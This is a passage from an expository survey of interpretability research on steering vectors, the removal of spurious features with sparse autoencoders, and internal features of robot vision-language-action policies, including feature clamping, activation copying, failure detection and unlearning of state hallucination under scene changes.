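To test whether a direction influences what a language model writes, researchers can add it to the activations. A common choice is the difference between two averages,

v = mean(x with the behaviour) − mean(x without it).

Researchers add a steering vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength, at one or more layers while the model runs. Like a probe, the vector comes from one set of examples and may not work on others.

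Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors often transfer well, but that for several behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the original and changed prompts. According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the changes were added instructions that encouraged or opposed the behaviour. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, which are now several generations old.

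Some failures on new prompts have causes other than the shift. Even on prompts like the training ones, the vector's effect varied greatly, and on a significant share of them it pushed the model in the opposite direction from the intended one. This was partly because the models were biased towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". To measure the effect of the shift, we would have to compare the variation on familiar prompts with that on new ones.

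Later work checks the examples used to make a steering vector for signs that it will work poorly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several families of models, steering works better when the activations of examples with the behaviour lie further from those of examples without it. This check needs no new prompts, but without them it can't show how a particular new kind of prompt will differ.

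The choice of which output to measure can also affect whether steering transfers. Bajwa and Poesio made a steering vector for high-stakes situations and tested it in two ways. First, they steered the model as it read a low-stakes conversation and asked it whether the stakes were high. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that steering moved the model's answers all the way to those it gives for high-stakes conversations. Second, they had the steered model write a reply, and another language model rated how strongly the reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10.

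On examples like the training ones, steering at twice the normal strength raised the rating of the replies from 4.08 to 7.54. On real conversations, it raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. The vector's effect on the model's yes-or-no answers carried over to these conversations, where it was 1.34, but most of its effect on the replies did not. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human ones.

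The same experiment shows that a good probe may steer a model poorly. On the real conversations, logistic regression detected high stakes slightly better than the difference of averages (AUROC 0.774 against 0.737), but its direction had an effect of only 0.32 on the model's answers. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, this ordering did not hold. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using the difference of averages, which slightly favours that method.

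Ravulapalli and colleagues instead chose a new steering direction for each prompt, from the word the model gave towards the word the probe predicted. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It corrected 10% to 67% of errors, compared with 2% to 18% for random directions of the same size, so the information the probe found could change these models' answers. Even steering towards the known correct word corrected only 18% of errors in one model, though it corrected all of them in two others. The researchers tested this on the kind of prompt used to fit the probes, so the results don't show that the corrections would survive a distribution shift.

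### Removing features that should not matter

If researchers know that a classifier relies on a proxy, they can try to remove the proxy instead of collecting new labels. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) tested this on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right by using either profession or gender. The same ambiguity arises when an agent is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so gender no longer predicted the label.

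The classifier predicted profession from a language model's activations. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features that contributed to its output. They looked at what activated each feature and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote language associated with women in biographies of women. This almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender.

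For comparison, they removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. This worked no better than choosing features by their own judgement, even though it used labels that the method is meant to do without. The method still depends on someone knowing that gender is the wrong cue and recognising it in the features. If a feature combined gender and profession, setting it to zero would also remove useful information.

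Later studies replaced the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned the procedure into a score for comparing autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For example, if the original classifier is 60% accurate on balanced data, a classifier trained on balanced data is 95% accurate, and removing features raises the original's accuracy to 88%, the score is 0.8. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used this score to evaluate groups of autoencoders. It used a probe trained to predict the unwanted cue to choose which features to remove. That makes the test easy to repeat, but it requires labels for the cue, so it does not show that researchers could find a cue they hadn't thought of.

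*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the removal with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and also found that setting features to zero accounted for most of the improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) searched for features by fitting a classifier that uses only a few autoencoder features, ranking them by weight and having a person pick out the ones related to gender. This took fewer features and much less time than the original method, particularly in large models.

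All of these studies used the same collection of biographies, where the proxy is easy for people to recognise. They also removed features from a classifier that researchers had added to the language model. A large change in that classifier's predictions is evidence of how the classifier uses gender features, but the language model might use the same features quite differently when it writes its own text.

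## Internal features of robot policies in changed scenes

A vision-language-action policy controls a robot arm using much the same kind of network as the language models in the previous section. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. These policies often fail after small changes to the scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark in which slightly moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to 0%, and that of the newer π0.5 to at most 38%.

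### From image and instruction to arm movement

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two parts. The backbone is a vision-language model with 18 layers. It turns each camera image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the words of the instruction. The action expert is a smaller network, also with 18 layers, that reads from the layers of the backbone. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of movements. In simulations by Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, this sequence covers 50 time steps. The robot carries out the first five, and then the policy starts again from new images.

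OpenVLA's 7-billion-parameter language model outputs actions itself, without a separate action expert. It produces each action as a series of tokens, as it would produce words, and then receives a new image. In LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, an action consists of seven numbers, six for moving and turning the hand and one for the gripper.

Every movement a robot makes changes the next image its policy receives, so a small error can lead to situations that never occurred in training, even in a familiar scene. As in CoinRun, there is often no single correct action, so most studies record whether the robot completed the task, not whether each movement was right.

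To find features in such a policy, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on its activations, without any labels. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes a number αᵢ ≥ 0 for each feature and rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢ · uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset. One common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ αᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Other versions keep only the k largest values. Researchers then compare each feature's activity with recordings of the robot to work out what the feature responds to.

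### The dispute over memorized features

Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each time step into one vector. They argue that a time step is the natural unit of robot behaviour. They also wanted to save storage, because keeping every token's activations for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for the 2,000 episodes they used from DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots.

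They call a feature general if it becomes active at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes. A memorized feature responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. For each dataset, they fitted a classifier to 30 features that they had labelled by hand. The LIBERO classifier is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·r),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The other three statistics are averages over those episodes: o is how many times the feature switches on, a is its peak activation, and r is the length of a burst of activity as a share of the episode.

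| Policy and data | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

The formula can classify general features as memorized. A feature that activates once in every episode has o = 1 and c = 1, which gives it a probability of about 38% of being general before the two smaller terms. Swann and colleagues describe a feature of this kind that marks the robot's starting position in 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the task, and the classifier gives it about 27%. A DROID feature for grasping lids was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction mentions a lid, but it also counts as memorized because few episodes involve lids. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate the number of general features.

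They put more weight on the comparison between datasets, which suggests that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. But each dataset has its own classifier. For example, a feature might switch on 1.5 times per episode on average, in half of all episodes, for a fifth of the episode each time. If its peak activation is close to zero, the LIBERO formula gives it 37% and the DROID formula 57%. The trend may be real, but part of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8% could come from the difference between the formulas. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later used the same four statistics, plus three more, to sort the features of several robot models.

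Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the low share of general features results from the method. Averaging the tokens mixes information that the policy represents separately, and a person who names a feature from its most active episodes never tests the name on other episodes. Their own method, MIND, gives the autoencoder one vector per token and chooses feature names by a fixed rule.

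The rule starts from a list of concepts. State concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closes next". A feature can take a concept as its name if

- the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature is active (precision),
- the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall), and
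- the feature has been active at least 50 times.

MIND tries four thresholds for counting a feature as active, from zero to 30% of the feature's highest value. Among the combinations of name and threshold that qualify, it picks the one with the highest recall. The feature must then pass again on held-out episodes with the same name and threshold. It must also be active in at least five of those episodes, with no more than half of its activity in any one.

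Of the 16,384 features in each OpenVLA autoencoder, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at unseen starting positions. Raw activations, neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no such features. This is good evidence that the policy contains features with stable meanings. But there were at most 59 of them, less than 0.4% of the total, which is no larger a share than Swann and colleagues found for OpenVLA. The true share could be higher, because a general feature gets no name if its concept is missing from the list. There were many more in π0.5, where the same study's failure detector used 4,425 named features covering only 31 concepts.

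The two groups also mean different things by a general feature. Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule has a recall floor of 5%, so a feature can keep its name while missing 95% of the cases where the concept is true. Swann and colleagues might well call that feature memorized, because features score higher on their measure when they appear in many episodes. Ahmed and colleagues did not run their naming rule on averaged tokens or Swann and colleagues' classifier on their own features, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging.

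Other evidence on averaging is mixed. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with an autoencoder's reconstructions. When they averaged over the 50 action tokens, success in LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstructions captured over 95% of the variance. Averaging therefore discards something π0.5 needs to act, but it made little difference in another policy, SmolVLA. Swann and colleagues also tried an autoencoder on separate tokens, though they still merged each camera image into one token. They found its features harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of being general.

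### Clamping a named feature

For a decision concept such as "left", precision in MIND measures how often the policy moves left when the feature is active, whether or not moving left is correct. This differs from reliability in the sense used for channel 121. A feature could keep 100% precision in a changed scene while the arm goes to the wrong place every time.

To test whether features influence actions, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest recorded value. They held it there at every step while OpenVLA attempted a task not used to train the autoencoder or name the features. They tested fourteen motion concepts, counting the same direction separately for each group of tasks. For twelve of them, clamping raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. After twenty steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from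 where it was without clamping.

Clamping other features by the same multiple, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 0.08. The two exceptions among the fourteen were both downward movements, with shares that rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54. Adding the directions of all the features named for moving down raised both shares to 1.00, so the information seems to be spread over several features. Each concept had only six to eight starting positions, but the effects are far larger than those of the controls. When no feature passed the naming test for a concept, the researchers clamped the one that matched it best, so some of the results come from features that had not passed.

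In π0.5, the same edit moved the arm the wrong way. The feature named for +x movement was active almost only when the arm was about to move that way, yet clamping it lowered the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Clamping a feature labelled −x, whose precision was too low for MIND to name it, raised the share to 1.00 and reduced task success from 100% to zero. Probes trained with labels also pointed opposite to the direction that causes the movement, so the autoencoder is not the cause of the reversal.

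The way π0.5 refines its movements may explain this, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the right movement is 10 cm and the current draft is 8 cm, so the network should add 2 cm. If an edit makes the network represent the draft as 12 cm, the network will subtract 2 cm instead. A feature that records the current draft would then predict the final movement well, but increasing the feature would push the movement in the opposite direction.

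A feature can also have no influence. When Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 along random feature directions in the last layer of the backbone, they measured exactly zero movement, probably because the action expert never reads that layer's output. Many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects, but two of their general features worked as expected in the three tasks they tried for each. Strengthening one made the gripper hover above the object, and strengthening the other made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

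### How much the scenes changed

The held-out tests in MIND involve several kinds of variation:

| Policy | Episodes for choosing names | Episodes for testing them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | Nine tasks, twelve starting positions each | Eight other starting positions, and a tenth task |
| π0.5, simulated | Objects moved by up to 12–13 cm and turned by up to 45° | New layouts of the same kind |
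| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Two tasks, one with varying camera distance and lighting | Later episodes of the same tasks |
| π0.5, physical robot | Two tasks, one fixed camera | Five other attempts at each task |

A new starting position is a small change, and the tenth OpenVLA task comes from the same group as the other nine. Moved objects are a bigger challenge for π0.5, which failed 120 of the first 400 attempts. But the researchers also chose the names on layouts with moved objects, so the test shows only whether names carry over from some of these layouts to others. The same is true of the changing camera in LingBot-VLA, a policy for two-armed robots, where 37 to 39 of 74 concepts had a feature whose name carried over.

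None of these tests involves naming features with the camera in one position and then checking the names with it in another, which would be equivalent to testing a frozen probe on a new kind of text. Reporting precision separately for successful and failed attempts would also help, because a "bowl grasped" feature could be accurate overall even if most of its errors occur when the robot misses the bowl.

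Grant and colleagues created a larger mismatch between activations and object positions by recording a policy's activations during one task and copying them into the same policy as it attempted another task in another scene. π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rates were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. A rate of 50% would mean that the arm's movements resembled the recorded task and the current one equally often.

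In tests on a physical arm, the researchers moved the original object 10 to 15 cm after recording the activations. When they copied in the recorded activations, the arm grasped at the old position in all 50 runs. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and closed on empty air otherwise. The researchers conclude that the activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why such policies fail when objects move.

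The 99.6% result for π0.5 in simulation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, which are its last two layers if numbering starts at zero, for all action tokens at every time step. Very little computation remains between those layers and the movement, so even a policy that found every object by sight would have coordinates for its next movement there, and copying them would replay the old movement. Copying activations from earlier layers would be more informative, since later layers could still adjust the movement to the new image.

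A simpler experiment in the same study shows a policy relying on a proxy. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed 96.0% of attempts in one group of LIBERO tasks with an empty instruction, compared with 99.2% with the correct one. In another group, removing the instruction reduced success from 98.8% to 12.0%. Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the task can be identified from the scene alone. When it can, the policy can succeed in training without using the instruction, just as a mouse can find cheese in the corner without detecting it.

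### Detecting that an attempt is failing

Feature activity may indicate an error even when nobody knows which features caused it. The failure detector in MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over three recent time windows, and how often it switched on or off. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a failure score.

For π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues scored the named features with a tree-based model instead of the logistic regression. On 77 failed and 88 successful attempts, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 (95% interval 0.980 to 1.000), compared with 0.988 (0.973 to 0.999) for a detector that used all the activations. The named-feature detector caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6%. These differences amount to about three more failures caught and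 two or three fewer false alarms, so the main advantage is that the inputs have names. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other detector, so both typically detect failures already in progress rather than predict them.

Detection was much weaker elsewhere. On the LingBot-VLA task with varying camera distance and lighting, the AUROC was 0.58. Most of those failures happened after the short opening period the detector could use, so the changing camera may not explain the low score. On the physical robot, the standard version scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other, with intervals that include 0.5, the score for random guessing. The operator had cut off failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

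Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, changed the images given to OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks and ran 100 attempts for each kind of image. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced success from 57% to 17%. They then trained linear probes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts with the rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a baseline that measured how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image.

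When the researchers shifted the image sideways instead and kept the probe frozen, its AUROC fell to 0.689. The AUROC of a cruder detector, which used the difference between the average activations in failed and successful attempts, fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. The probe may therefore have learned details of the particular attempts. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they state that the 0.972 is not evidence of prediction in new episodes. With a third change, to the colours, the policy failed none of 100 attempts, which is puzzling because it failed 43 of 100 with unaltered images.

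Despite the high AUROC, the warnings were also too frequent for an operator to use. The threshold was set so that only 5% of steps in ordinary attempts should exceed it, but the best probe gave 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often failed on such images.

### From an alarm to the feature responsible

MIND also reports which concepts contributed most to an alarm. With the logistic regression, the failure score is a weighted sum, so the method can split it exactly. If zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, wⱼ its weight and z̄ⱼ its average in successful attempts, then

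contributionⱼ = wⱼ · (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the detector raised its alarm 32 steps after the failure began. The feature for closing the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence for the detector's score, while no feature for holding the bowl ever became active. This percentage does not measure how much the feature influenced the robot's movement. The policy may have closed the gripper too early. But the gripper feature could also have contributed because the arm kept trying to grasp after the first attempt had failed, in which case its activity would be a result of the error.

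A language model that wrote short explanations from these records named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and a simple rule applied to the same records got 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the list of concepts, which does not cover all the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. The same features detected OpenVLA's failures with AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 but did not reliably identify the type of failure.

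In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied an error they call state hallucination, in which the arm carries on as if it held an object it never grasped. For example, the gripper closes in empty space, moves to the destination and opens there. Touching the object but failing to grasp it does not count by itself.

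They divided attempts into successes without hallucination, failures with it and failures without it. The third group matters because a feature that is active in every kind of failure may have nothing to do with this error. For each feature and each region of the image, they took the peak activation in every attempt and averaged it within each group. With H for failures with hallucination, S for successes and N for other failures, their score for choosing features to suppress simplifies to

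2.5·H − 1.5·S − N.

A feature with H = 4, S = 0 and N = 0 scores 10, while one that is equally active in all failures (H = N = 4, S = 0) scores 6. The score therefore favours features specific to hallucination but does not exclude those that indicate failure in general.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the policy to make the chosen features less active in failed attempts and features associated with success more active in successful ones. They tested this on OpenVLA and π0.5, both in simulations, which included altered images, and on a physical robot arm. On average, hallucination fell by 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1 points, and the retrained policies kept 89% of the behaviours that had worked before.

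This comes closer to a causal test than an alarm does, because the researchers changed the policy and its behaviour improved. But the retraining affects many features at once, so the gains cannot be attributed to any one of them. A feature that activates around a missed grasp may cause the movements that follow or merely respond to the empty gripper. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) suppressed features linked to particular events, and Grant and colleagues report that this reduced the success of OpenVLA and π0.5. This shows that the features matter for doing the task, but not that they cause its failures.

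To test whether a feature caused a particular wrong movement, researchers could reset the simulator to just before the error and rerun the policy with the same random numbers. They would set only that feature to the value it had at the same stage of a similar successful attempt. If the gripper then stayed open until it reached the bowl, and equally large changes to other features did not have this effect, the feature would be a cause of the gripper closing too early. Repeating the test with the camera or the bowl in new positions would show whether the same feature is responsible after each kind of change.
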